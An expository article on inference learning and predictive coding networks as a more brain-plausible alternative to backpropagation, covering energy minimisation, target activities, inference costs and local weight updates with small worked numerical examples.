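# Inference learning as an alternative to backpropagation

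## Backpropagation and the objections to it as a model of the brain

Inference learning (IL) is an algorithm for training artificial neural networks. The standard algorithm, backpropagation (BP), measures the error at a network's output, calculates how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts the connections accordingly. IL first changes the neurons' activities, which gives each layer its own target, and then adjusts each layer's connections to bring it closer to that target. The method grew out of models of the visual cortex, and much of the interest in it comes from a long-standing doubt about whether a brain could carry out BP.

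### A layered network and how it learns

A network of the simplest kind is a stack of layers, each holding a list of numbers, the activities of its neurons. Weights, one for each connection, link every layer to the next. They are the counterpart of synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells influence one another. To get an answer from the network, a computer sets the lowest layer to the input (the pixel values of a photograph, for instance) and works upwards, computing each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the signals from the layer below. This is the forward pass:

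$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_{n+1} = W_n f(h_n)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_n$ are the activities of layer $n$, called feedforward activities, and $W_n$ is the matrix of weights from layer $n$ to layer $n+1$. The function $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each activity, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Without it, a network with many layers could compute no more than a network with one. The network's output is $h_N$, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

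In supervised learning every training input comes with a correct answer $y$. The loss $L$ measures how far the output is from $y$, in the simplest case as $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - h_N\|^2$. Training means finding weights that make the loss small across many examples, usually by gradient descent. This procedure computes the slope of the loss for each weight (how fast $L$ rises as that weight rises), multiplies it by a small number $\alpha$, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Computing the slope over a whole dataset at every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a few randomly drawn examples, called a mini-batch. The weights move by the average of the changes computed for each example. BP relies on this averaging. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation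 for learning beyond backpropagation*, point out that averaging helps to stabilise training, whereas an animal has to learn from each experience as it arrives.

Consider a network with one neuron per layer and without $f$. Let the input be 1, both weights 1 and the desired output 3. The hidden neuron then has activity 1, the output is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3-1)^2 = 2$.

### How backpropagation assigns blame

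A weight that leads straight to the output is easy to correct because the error there can be measured directly. A weight lower down affects the output only through the layers above it, and determining how much it contributes to the error is the credit assignment problem. BP solves this problem with the chain rule, which expresses a weight's effect on the loss as the product of the signal arriving through the connection, $f(h_n)$, and the receiving neuron's error term, $\delta$. The error term is the rate at which the loss would fall if that neuron became more active.

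$$\Delta W_n = \alpha\,\delta_{n+1} f(h_n)^T, \qquad \delta_N = y - h_N, \qquad \delta_n = f'(h_n) \odot W_n^T \delta_{n+1}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron it comes from times the error term of the neuron it goes to. For an output neuron, the error term is the correct output minus the actual output. For a hidden neuron, it is the sum of the error terms in the next layer, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to it, times $f'$, the slope of $f$ at the hidden neuron's current activity. So a hidden neuron has a large error term if it connects strongly to output neurons whose activity is too low.

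In the small network, the output's error term is $3 - 1 = 2$, and the hidden neuron's is $1 \times 2 = 2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights go from 1 to 1.2. The next forward pass gives $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$, and the loss drops from 2 to about 1.22. The hidden neuron's activity stays at 1 while the error terms and weight updates are calculated, and changes only on the next forward pass because of the new weights.

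### The biological objections

In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) called most neural nets of the day "unrealistic in important respects". The complaints have changed little since. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) both object to backpropagation's matching forward and backward weights and its reliance on information from distant parts of the network.

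The objection about distant information is that BP adjusts each synapse using information that the synapse is unlikely to have. On the usual account, a synapse's strength changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, perhaps with some influence from a neuromodulator, a chemical that reaches many synapses at once. In the small network, however, BP changes the lower weight by $\alpha \times (3-1) \times W_1 \times 1$, where $W_1$ is the strength of a different synapse. In a network of twenty layers, the formula for the lowest weights involves the weights of every layer above. A computer can use this formula because the network itself only computes forwards and a separate algorithm works out the errors, as Whittington and Bogacz (2019) observe in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*. A brain has no such separate algorithm. It could instead broadcast one overall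 score to all its synapses, but learning of that kind slows down badly as networks grow. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, explain that the estimate of each neuron's contribution becomes noisier as the number of neurons increases.

*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* acknowledges that sending errors back through separate feedback connections would make each synapse's updates local, but this would require the feedback weights to equal the forward ones. This is because the error terms come down through $W_n^T$, the transpose of the matrix that carried activity up. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would produce, but Whittington and Bogacz note that they are not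 always present, and that even where they are, the two strengths would still have to be matched somehow. Sending the information back along the same axon would not solve the problem, since such transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity.

This objection is now weaker. Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the transposed weights with fixed random ones, and the network still learned. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, it reached 2.1% error, against 2.4% for BP. During training, the forward weights come to align roughly with the random feedback, and a teaching signal within 90 degrees of BP's still pushes the hidden neurons in a useful direction. Layered networks can therefore apparently learn without the exact symmetry that BP requires, at least on tasks of this size.

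Another mismatch is that BP's error terms travel down the network without changing the activities they are meant to correct. Alonso, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning*, find this hard to reconcile with the cortex, where forward and feedback signals run through highly interconnected circuits. Random feedback does not remove the mismatch, since in the simple models of Lillicrap and colleagues the teaching signal also leaves forward activity unchanged. Song and colleagues point to experiments in which animals predict a delivery of juice, and the reward rapidly changes activity in the taste cortex and several other regions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the recordings show that outcomes alter activity but not whether the altered activity then guides changes in the synapses.

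Bengio, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning*, have a longer list. Besides symmetric weights, it includes the following:

- BP's backward pass is purely linear, while biological neurons mix linear and nonlinear operations.
- The feedback pathway would need to know the slope $f'$ of every neuron at its current activity.
- Real neurons send spikes, which are all-or-nothing, and not continuous values.
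- Forward and backward phases would have to alternate to a precise clock.
- It is unclear where the correct answers would come from.

The last of these objections applies to all supervised methods, including IL, because they all need a target. Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that mismatches between expected and actual perceptions could supply one.

Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, turned objections like these into requirements. A neuron should compute only from the inputs it receives, weighted by its connections. Changes to a synapse should depend only on the activity of the two neurons it joins and, possibly, a neuromodulator. The network should run with as little external control as possible, and its wiring should be consistent with basic facts about the neocortex. IL meets some of these requirements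 better than others.

These objections count less against BP as a theory of the brain than one might think, because they concern its mechanism, and there is some evidence that the brain achieves a similar result. Whittington and Bogacz mention in their 2019 review that artificial networks trained on image recognition or navigation develop representations like those in the corresponding brain areas. Researchers also keep finding circuits that could implement BP. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) built a model of several cortical areas that implements BP, using dedicated populations of cells to represent errors. They also say that it remains unclear how the brain computes and passes on such neuron-specific errors. The textbook procedure looks biologically implausible, but a different mechanism that produces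 similar weight changes does not.

### From visual cortex to supervised learning

IL developed from predictive coding, a theory of perception. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, traces the theory to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that perception is unconscious inference, and to Horace Barlow's idea that the brain saves effort by removing predictable content from its signals. By the 1990s David Mumford had proposed that higher areas of the cortex send predictions down and lower areas send only the prediction errors back up. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned this idea into a working model of the visual cortex to explain why a visual neuron's response depends partly on what lies outside the patch of the scene it responds to directly. Their network learned from natural images without supervision and developed representations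 similar to those in the visual cortex.

Whittington and Bogacz had to reverse this arrangement for supervised tasks. In the perceptual model, the data are at the bottom and predictions descend towards them. The 2017 version puts the input pattern at the top and the desired output at the bottom, so that predictions run from input to output, as in an ordinary network. They justify the reversal with the example of a child learning the sounds of letters. The visual cortex receives the letter's shape and the auditory cortex receives its sound. The model covers the path from the associative areas between them down to the auditory cortex.

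During training, their network holds its input and output fixed, which is called clamping. The activities in between then change until they reach a steady state that lowers an energy, which in the basic form is half the sum of squared prediction errors. The weights change only after that, by a Hebbian rule, which uses just the activity on either side of the synapse. For certain parameters, these weight changes converge to those of BP. When the output is left free, as in testing, the prediction errors fall to zero and the network produces the same output as an ordinary feedforward network with the same weights. As Song and colleagues note, the loss is the same function of the weights for both networks, so a difference in performance comes from the learning rule and not from the network.

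### One procedure, several names

A predictive coding network (PCN) is a network in which each layer predicts the activity of the next and the errors are explicit quantities. Inference learning (IL) is the usual algorithm for training one. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) uses the terms this way. "Inference" refers to the inference phase, when activities change while weights stay fixed. Song and colleagues call the underlying principle prospective configuration, in which activity first moves to where it should be after learning and the weights then consolidate it. All the simulations in the main text of their paper use PCNs, so "IL", "training a PCN" and "prospective configuration" describe the same procedure for most purposes.

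The overlap isn't perfect. Song and colleagues also find prospective configuration in other energy-based networks, such as Hopfield networks, an older model of memory. Conversely, some researchers have constrained PCNs to imitate BP, for example by making the supervision signal vanishingly weak, so that the activities don't move much before the weights do. Song's doctoral thesis, *Predictive Coding Inspires Effective Alternatives to Backpropagation* (2021), presents a variant whose weight updates exactly equal BP's. Results for these variants are weak evidence about ordinary IL. Van Zwol and colleagues also warn that some authors use "PCN" for networks that borrow only the architecture and learn by BP.

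Neuroscience papers tend to use "forward" for the direction in which errors travel, while machine-learning papers usually use it for the direction from input to output. The notation below follows the machine-learning convention, with layer 0 as the input, and takes most of its symbols from Alonso and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $W_n$ | Weights from layer $n$ to layer $n+1$ |
| $h_n$ | Feedforward activity of layer $n$ |
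| $\hat h_n$ | Target activity: the activity of layer $n$ at the end of the inference phase |
| $p_n$ | Local prediction of layer $n$ from the layer before it, $W_{n-1}f(\hat h_{n-1})$ |
| $e_n$ | Local prediction error, $\hat h_n - p_n$ |
| $\delta_n$ | BP's error term for layer $n$ |
| $L$, $F$ | Loss and energy |
| $\alpha$ | Learning rate |

### Three meanings of stability

Papers on IL use the word "stable" for largely unrelated properties. One is learning-rate stability, the ability to keep reducing the loss over a wide range of learning rates. Even in the small network, BP reduces the loss only at some learning rates. The loss falls at a learning rate of 0.1, but at a rate of 1 both weights jump from 1 to 3, the output becomes 9, and the loss rises from 2 to 18. Alonso and colleagues mean learning-rate stability when they call stability arguably IL's main advantage over BP.

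Stability can also mean that the activities settle during the inference phase. Inference changes the activities in steps, separate from the weight updates, and if these steps are too large, the activities can overshoot and oscillate ever more widely instead of settling. BP doesn't have this problem because it doesn't adjust its activities iteratively.

The size of the signals can also change as a network gets wider or deeper. An error that halves at each of ten layers ends up at about a thousandth of its original size, while one that doubles at each layer ends up at about a thousand times its original size. In a wider network, each neuron adds up more inputs, so its activity can grow unless the weights shrink. The lowest layers may receive almost no error signal even if the network's activities settle and it remains stable at almost any learning rate.

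## How target activities are found by minimising an energy

The inference phase changes the hidden activities in small steps that lower the energy, until they settle at the target activities. In the small network (input 1, both weights 1, desired output 3), the hidden neuron starts at its feedforward activity of 1 and settles at 2.

### The energy, term by term

Alonso and colleagues write the energy in a general form:

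$$F = L(y, \hat h_N) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\gamma_n}{2}\,\|\hat h_n - p_n\|^2 + \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \frac{\gamma_n^{\text{decay}}}{2}\,\|\hat h_n\|^2, \qquad p_n = W_{n-1} f(\hat h_{n-1})$$

During inference, $\hat h_n$ is the current activity of layer $n$, and its final value is the target activity. $L$ is the loss at the output layer. The middle sum adds up each layer's squared prediction error, weighted by a positive number $\gamma_n$. The last sum penalises large activities, but most implementations leave it out.

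If the output layer sits exactly at the correct answer $y$, the term $L$ is zero. With every $\gamma_n$ equal to 1 and no penalty, the energy then reduces to its basic form:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \|e_n\|^2$$

The examples below use this form unless otherwise noted. The correct answer $y$ still has an effect because the last error is now $e_N = y - p_N$, the difference between the answer and the last hidden layer's current prediction. Some papers apply $f$ after the weights instead of before them, which changes the formulas slightly. Alonso and colleagues found little difference in performance between the two versions.

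The squared terms in the energy have a statistical justification. Suppose each layer's activity equals the prediction from below plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The hidden activities with the lowest energy are then the most probable ones, given the input and the correct output. This is why many papers call $F$ the free energy, a term from Bayesian statistics, and call the weighting $\gamma_n$ a precision, meaning the inverse of the noise variance. The inference phase does not depend on this interpretation.

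### How a hidden layer moves

The activity of a hidden layer affects two of the errors. It appears directly in the layer's own error, $e_n = \hat h_n - p_n$, and it also produces the prediction inside the next layer's error, $e_{n+1} = \hat h_{n+1} - W_n f(\hat h_n)$. Differentiating half the square of $e_n$ with respect to $\hat h_n$ gives $e_n$. For the next layer's error, the chain rule gives $-f'(\hat h_n) \odot W_n^T e_{n+1}$. Moving downhill means going against the sum of the two, so each step changes the activity by

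$$\Delta \hat h_n = \epsilon\left(-e_n + f'(\hat h_n) \odot W_n^T e_{n+1}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The term $-e_n$ pulls the layer back towards the prediction from below. The other term pushes it in the direction that would improve its own prediction of the layer above. The layer stops moving when the pull and the push cancel. Only the errors of the layer itself and of its upper neighbour enter the calculation, although the upper error still arrives through $W_n^T$, the same transposed weights that cause BP's weight transport problem.

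The small network has only one activity to find, and its energy is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat h_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - \hat h_1)^2$$

At the start $\hat h_1 = 1$, so the hidden error is 0, the output error is 2 and the energy is 2, the same as BP's loss. With a step size of 0.1, the hidden activity moves to 1.2, then to 1.36, and the remaining distance to 2 shrinks by a fifth at every step. After 25 steps the activity is 1.996. At exactly 2 both errors are 1, their effects on the hidden neuron cancel, and the energy is 1.

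The mismatch of 2, which was all at the output to begin with, is now shared between the two layers. The output's energy has fallen from 2 to 0.5, and the hidden layer's has risen from 0 to 0.5. In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) plotted the same shift in a nonlinear four-layer network with random weights, where the output loss fell throughout the inference phase and the energy of the other layers rose.

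The step size matters here too. A step of 0.5 takes the hidden neuron from 1 to 2 in one update. A step of 1 makes it alternate between 1 and 3 forever, and any larger step makes the swings grow.

### The procedure from start to finish

For one training example, the standard algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set layer 0 to the input, run a forward pass, and start every activity $\hat h_n$ at its feedforward value $h_n$.
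2. Clamp the output layer, either at the correct answer or part of the way there.
3. Calculate the prediction errors of all layers, then move all the hidden activities by one step.
4. Repeat step 3 a set number of times, and only then change the weights so as to reduce each layer's remaining error.

The hidden activities could start at any values, not only those from the forward pass in step 1. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) compared four starting points in a five-layer network that learned to classify small pictures of clothing (the FashionMNIST dataset): random values, zeros, the values left from the previous batch, and the feedforward values. Only the feedforward values allowed the network to train with few inference steps. With 100 steps, all four reached similar accuracy, so the starting point mostly affects how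 long inference takes.

Alonso and colleagues found a larger effect. They tracked the loss the network would have after its weight update, plus a penalty on the size of that update. From a feedforward start, inference brought this sum close to zero. From random starts, inference also lowered the sum but left it far from the minimum.

Hard clamping in step 2 fixes the output layer at $y$. Soft clamping lets the output layer settle between $y$ and the current prediction. For a squared-error loss, Alonso, Krichmar and Neftci (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Optimization in Predictive Coding Networks*, give its position at each step as

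$$\hat h_N = \frac{1}{1+\gamma_N}\,y + \frac{\gamma_N}{1+\gamma_N}\,p_N$$

A larger $\gamma_N$ makes the clamp softer. With $\gamma_N = 1$, the output settles halfway between the answer and the prediction. In the small network, the hidden neuron then settles at $5/3$ and the output at $7/3$, which divides the original mismatch of 2 equally among the hidden error, the output error, and the remaining distance to the answer. In one version of IL from the 2022 paper by Alonso and colleagues, the learning rate controls the softness. A very small learning rate leaves the output near its feedforward value, and a very large one brings it to $y$.

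Most experiments fix the number of steps in advance. Alonso and colleagues used 25 steps to get near convergence and 12 in a faster version. Pinchetti and colleagues report that about five steps per layer is usual.

### Where the targets end up

In a network without the nonlinear function $f$, the resting point has a formula. Setting the update for layer $n$ to zero and collecting the terms in $\hat h_n$ gives the result that Millidge and colleagues call the linear equilibrium:

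$$\hat h_n = (I + W_n^T W_n)^{-1}\left(W_{n-1}\hat h_{n-1} + W_n^T \hat h_{n+1}\right)$$

The large bracket adds the prediction from below to a signal from above, and the inverse matrix in front rescales the sum. For the small network, the formula gives $(1+1)^{-1}(1+3) = 2$. In deeper networks, each layer's resting value depends on those of its neighbours, and the repeated small steps are a way of solving all the equations together. The energy of a linear network has a single lowest point, so the starting values cannot lead inference to a wrong answer. When Millidge and colleagues ran inference in three-layer linear networks, the activities quickly approached the values that the formula predicts. Nonlinear networks have no such formula in general.

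The formula also shows how IL relates to an older algorithm, target propagation, which gives every layer a target by inverting the network. A layer's target is the activity that would make the layers above it produce exactly the correct output. The calculation starts from $t_N = y$ and works downwards:

$$t_n = f^{-1}\left(W_n^{-1} t_{n+1}\right)$$

In the small network, the hidden neuron would need an activity of 3 to produce an output of 3, so its target under target propagation is 3. IL's target of 2 lies midway between this and the feedforward activity of 1. If the upper weight is $w$ instead of 1, the linear equilibrium becomes a weighted average of the two:

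$$\hat h_1 = \frac{1}{1+w^2}\,h_1 + \frac{w^2}{1+w^2}\cdot\frac{y}{w}$$

IL's target is therefore close to target propagation's when the upper weight is strong, and close to the feedforward activity when it is weak. With $w = 0.1$, target propagation's target would be 30, because the connection passes on only a tenth of the activity, while IL's is about 1.29.

When the network is clamped at both ends, the activities end up between their feedforward values and the targets of target propagation. Millidge and colleagues prove that the activities reach one of these extremes when one end is free. If the output is free, as in testing, they settle at their feedforward values. If the input is free and the output is clamped, each layer can take whatever value produces the activities of the layer above, and the activities settle at the targets of target propagation. The second proof assumes that $f$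 and all the weight matrices are invertible, which is rarely true in realistic networks. Without inverses, several sets of activities may fit equally well, and inference settles on one of them. In a simulated five-layer network with a free input, the activities moved to the predicted targets, and the layers nearest the output reached them first.

Weighting the errors has a similar effect to freeing one end. Millidge and colleagues multiply the output's part of the energy by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the rest by $1-\lambda$. The hidden target in the small network is then $1 + 2\lambda$, which goes from the feedforward activity to the target-propagation value as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The proofs cover linear networks, but the same pattern appeared in simulations of a nonlinear three-layer network. As the upper errors were weighted more heavily, the resting activities became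 more similar to the targets of target propagation, and the errors less similar to BP's.

Practical versions of target propagation cannot invert a real network exactly, so they train a second set of weights to approximate the inverse. Errors in those weights can make learning unstable, and later versions add a correction for them. IL needs no second set of weights, but it has to search for the targets again for each example.

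### A regularised Gauss-Newton step

IL's targets also have a description in terms of optimisation. The Gauss-Newton method improves a guess by pretending that the function is linear near the guess and solving for the change that would remove the error. Suppose that layer $n$ changes by $\Delta$ from its feedforward activity. The output then changes by roughly $J\Delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the outputs respond to the layer's neurons. A plain Gauss-Newton step chooses $\Delta$ so that $J\Delta$ comes as close as possible to the output error $y - h_N$. When the output barely responds to a layer, this can require an enormous $\Delta$. The regularised method therefore adds a penalty on the size of the change, with strength $\mu$, and minimises

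$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - h_N - J\Delta\|^2 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\Delta\|^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta = (J^T J + \mu I)^{-1} J^T (y - h_N)$$

With $\mu = 1$, this expression is exactly IL's energy for a linear network with one hidden layer and a hard clamp. The hidden error $e_1$ is the change $\Delta$, and the output error $e_2$ is the error that remains after that change. According to Alonso and colleagues, IL's targets approximate such a regularised step in the general case. They contrast IL with difference target propagation, the corrected version of target propagation, which approximates the step without the penalty.

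The penalty makes a large difference when the upper weight is far from 1. The table shows how far three methods move the hidden neuron's activity from its feedforward value of 1, with the lower weight fixed at 1 and the desired output at 3. The gradient step moves the activity down the slope of the loss, with a step size of 1.

| Upper weight | Gradient step | Gauss-Newton step | IL's step |
|---|---|---|---|
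| 0.1 | 0.29 | 29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | −70 | −0.7 | −0.69 |

With a weak weight, IL's step is close to the gradient step, and with a strong weight it is close to the Gauss-Newton step. In both cases it avoids the extreme value that the other method produces.

### What inference costs

Matrix multiplication is the main computation in training. In a network with $N$ weight matrices, BP uses $N$ matrix products for the forward pass, $N-1$ to send error terms back and $N$ to calculate the weight changes, for a total of $3N-1$. Each step of inference uses $N$ products for the predictions and $N-1$ to carry errors down to the hidden layers. Inference with $T$ steps therefore takes $T(2N-1)$ products, and the weight changes add another $N$. For a network with four weight matrices and 15 steps, a common choice, the total is 109 products, compared with 11 for BP.

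This count assumes that the processor computes one product at a time. In principle, all layers could be updated at the same time, because each needs only its own error and its neighbour's. Pinchetti and colleagues therefore also count only the products that must be computed in sequence, which gives $2T$ for IL and $2N-1$ for BP. IL would be faster by this measure if it needed fewer steps than the network has layers, but the usual five steps per layer make it about five times slower. Current graphics processors and software also don't run the layers in parallel efficiently. The total work grows with the square of the depth, because a deeper network has more layers to update at each step and needs more steps.

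Deeper networks need more steps partly because the error takes time to travel. Take a longer chain with four weights of 1, and so three hidden neurons, and the same input of 1 and desired output of 3. After the forward pass, all three hidden neurons are at 1, and the only error is the 2 at the output. At rest, the hidden activities are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the error has spread along the chain so that all four errors are 0.5.

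With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves only the top hidden neuron, to 1.2. The other two don't move because the errors on both sides of them are still zero. On the second step the middle neuron moves to 1.02, and on the third the lowest neuron moves to 1.002. The standard algorithm calculates every error before it moves any activity, so the effect of the output error spreads down one layer per step.

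### Sequential updating

The simplest remedy is to update the layers one at a time. In the 2023 paper, Alonso and colleagues update the top hidden layer first and recalculate its error before updating the layer below. That error is no longer zero, so the next layer can move immediately, and a single sweep reaches the whole network. In the four-weight chain, one sweep takes the hidden neurons to 1.2, 1.02 and 1.002, so the lowest neuron gets as far as it did in three simultaneous steps. It has still moved by only 0.002, because the signal weakens on the way down just as it did with simultaneous updates.

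A sweep uses the same $2N-1$ products as a simultaneous step, so sequential inference saves computation by needing fewer sweeps than the standard method needs steps. Alonso and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a network of four hidden layers. Sequential inference reached about the same accuracy with one sweep as with five, while the standard method got markedly worse as the number of steps fell.

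Their later classification experiments used three sweeps. With four weight matrices, this takes 25 products per training step, less than a quarter of the 109 for standard inference but still more than twice BP's 11. On a laptop, training nevertheless took about as long as with BP. Accuracy depended heavily on the rule for scaling the weight changes. With a rule they designed for IL, a convolutional network (the usual type for images) reached 67.5% on CIFAR-10, against 67.8% for BP with plain gradient descent, so three sweeps can be enough to find good targets. Without that rule, the same short inference phase gave 50.7%.

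Sequential updating also prevents all layers from running at once. This matters little on an ordinary processor, but on hardware with a separate circuit for each layer, it would waste most of the parallelism that makes IL attractive there.

### Better starting values

Pinchetti and colleagues shorten inference by starting the activities closer to their final values. If a network sees an example again after its weights have changed only slightly, the old target activities are a good guess at the new ones. In the small network, the hidden neuron could start near 2, whereas a forward pass would reset it to about 1. Consecutive batches normally contain different examples, so the old activities don't fit the new inputs. Pinchetti and colleagues therefore average the final activities over all examples of each class in a batch, and start the next batch's examples of that class from the average.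 The method worked best when only the upper layers started from class averages and the lower ones still started from a forward pass.

They tested the class-average start with only about as many inference steps as the network had layers. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network AlexNet reached 75.4% accuracy with class averages, 66.7% with the ordinary feedforward start, and 75.8% with BP. On handwritten digits, the accuracies were 98.7%, 98.3% and 98.3%, respectively. Training was up to five times faster, measured by the number of products that must be computed one after another. In the most favourable case, on half of the digit data, the class-average start needed up to ten times fewer of these products than the feedforward start to come within 0.5% of the best accuracy.

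The large gap on CIFAR-10 is partly due to the short inference phase. In the FashionMNIST comparison, even random starts caught up once inference had 100 steps, so class averages may help much less when inference runs longer. Class averages also require labelled classes, and the simple version assumes that there are few classes and that each batch contains the same number of examples from each. At test time, when the label is unknown, the network goes back to the forward pass.

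For tasks without labels, Pinchetti and colleagues give each layer a memory that learns to recall suitable starting activities from the data. With this memory, a network that generated pictures of clothing produced good images after three steps. Networks that started from zero or random activities needed about 20 steps to reach the same quality. The memory adds some parameters, which also need training.

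### Sending the output error directly

A more radical change does away with the layer-by-layer journey. Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics*, start from the condition that holds when inference has finished. At rest, the pull and the push on each layer are equal, so its error is the next layer's error multiplied by a transposed Jacobian. Applying this rule repeatedly expresses every error in terms of the one at the output:

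$$e_n = \left(J_N J_{N-1} \cdots J_{n+1}\right)^T e_N$$

Here the Jacobian $J_k$ contains the rates at which layer $k$ responds to the layer below it. The approximation uses this relation from the beginning of inference, before it holds exactly. Each hidden layer receives the output error directly, through the product of Jacobians, so the error doesn't have to pass from layer to layer first. Deep feedback control, a learning method based on control theory, works this way, with a single controller steering the whole network towards the desired output.

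In a linear network with one hidden layer, such as the small network, the two procedures are identical. With two hidden layers, they reach the same resting point by different paths, and predictive coding is more damped. In simulated linear networks with eight layers, the approximation oscillated and ended at noticeably different activities. Nonlinear functions and large changes in the output increased the mismatch, because the Jacobians at the starting point no longer described the network well.

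Fayyazi and colleagues found two ways to reduce the mismatch. One is to recalculate the Jacobians periodically during inference. The other is nudging, which moves the output towards the correct answer in several small stages and lets the network settle after each. With nudging, the approximation reached 97.3% accuracy on handwritten digits. When they moved the trained weights into an ordinary PCN without further training, it scored 97.5%, so the two methods had learned compatible weights.

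The approximation seemed to learn faster per step of inference, as expected if the error no longer had to pass from layer to layer. But when Fayyazi and colleagues gave ordinary predictive coding the same nudges, it showed most of the same gain. Both nudged methods also needed more steps in total than standard predictive coding to get through the same number of examples, because each nudge requires its own period of settling. So far, sending the error directly has not reduced the computation that inference needs. It also makes IL less local, since the product of Jacobians contains the weights of all the layers above, as BP's error terms do.

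The comparison suggests an experiment on the brain. Near rest, the two schemes produce almost the same activity, so an experimenter could not easily distinguish them by recording settled activity. But if the experimenter disturbed one stage of a processing hierarchy, the stage before it would respond at once under predictive coding, whereas under central control it would respond only after the disturbance had reached the output.

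## How each layer learns from a local loss, and how this compares with backpropagation

At the end of the inference phase, each layer's prediction still differs from the next layer's target, and the weight update reduces this error. In the small network (input 1, both weights 1, desired output 3), the hidden target is 2 and both errors are 1. The lower weight should turn an input of 1 into 2, and the upper weight should turn a hidden activity of 2 into 3.

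### The plain update

The weights $W_n$ affect the energy only through the error of layer $n+1$. Half the square of that error is the local loss:

$$l_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h_{n+1} - W_n f(\hat h_n)\|^2$$

The targets stay fixed while the weights change, so each layer faces an ordinary linear regression: it has to predict one known list of numbers, $\hat h_{n+1}$, from another, $f(\hat h_n)$. A small increase in the weight between two neurons raises the prediction for the receiving neuron by that increase times the sending neuron's signal. The slope of the local loss is therefore minus the receiving neuron's error times the signal, and a step of gradient descent changes the weights by

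$$\Delta W_n = \alpha\, e_{n+1} f(\hat h_n)^T$$

The update to a weight is the error of the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron times the target activity of the sending (presynaptic) neuron. Engineers know this as the least-mean-squares rule, and it contains no weights from other layers.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the lower weight of the small network goes from 1 to 1.1 and the upper one from 1 to 1.2. The output becomes 1.32 and the loss falls from 2 to about 1.41. BP lowers the loss to about 1.22 at the same learning rate. IL makes less progress here because inference has halved the error each layer corrects.

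In networks that apply $f$ after the weights, the update rule also contains the slope $f'$, which is awkward for a brain and for analog hardware. *Analog-Friendly Predictive Coding Without Activation Derivatives* (Innocenti, 2026) removes the slope by replacing the squared error with a measure of error matched to $f$. This version reached 97.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.1% for ordinary IL, and 87.3% on FashionMNIST, compared with 88.9%.

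### The normalised update

The plain update removes only part of the local error. If the presynaptic activity stays at its target, the new weights reduce the error by a fraction $\alpha\|f(\hat h_n)\|^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, this is 10% for the lower weight of the small network and 40% for the upper one, whose presynaptic activity of 2 has a squared size of 4. Setting $\alpha$ to $1/\|f(\hat h_n)\|^2$ in each layer removes the whole error, which gives the normalised update:

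$$\Delta W_n = \frac{e_{n+1} f(\hat h_n)^T}{\|f(\hat h_n)\|^2}$$

In the small network, the lower weight changes by $1 \times 1/1 = 1$ and the upper one by $1 \times 2/4 = 0.5$. The weights become 2 and 1.5, so the next forward pass gives a hidden activity of 2 and an output of 3.

The same thing happens in any layered network that learns from a single example. After the normalised update, the target activities become the new feedforward activities. Alonso and colleagues prove this as follows, with $W_n'$ for the new weights:

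1. Apply the new weights to the presynaptic target activity. The result is the old prediction plus a correction, $W_n' f(\hat h_n) = p_{n+1} + e_{n+1}\,\frac{f(\hat h_n)^T f(\hat h_n)}{\|f(\hat h_n)\|^2}$.
2. The fraction equals 1, because a vector multiplied by itself gives its squared size. The new weights therefore produce $p_{n+1} + e_{n+1}$, which is $\hat h_{n+1}$ by the definition of the error.
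3. Run a new forward pass. Layer 0 holds the same input as before, so by step 2 layer 1 takes the value $\hat h_1$.
4. Layer 2 now receives $\hat h_1$ from below, so it takes the value $\hat h_2$. The argument repeats up to the output.

The proof holds whether or not the targets minimise the energy, so if inference stops early, the network still reproduces the activities it had reached. Under a soft clamp, the output moves only to its own target, which is 7/3 in the earlier example with $\gamma_N = 1$. The proof requires at least one non-zero presynaptic signal in every layer, since otherwise the update would divide by zero.

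Alonso and colleagues show that, of the many weight changes that would remove the errors, the normalised update is the smallest. Suppose a neuron receives signals of 2 and 1 and has an error of 1. The normalised update raises the two weights by 0.4 and 0.2, which raises the prediction by $0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1$. Raising only the first weight by 0.5 would also raise the prediction by 1, but the sum of squared changes would be 0.25 instead of 0.20.

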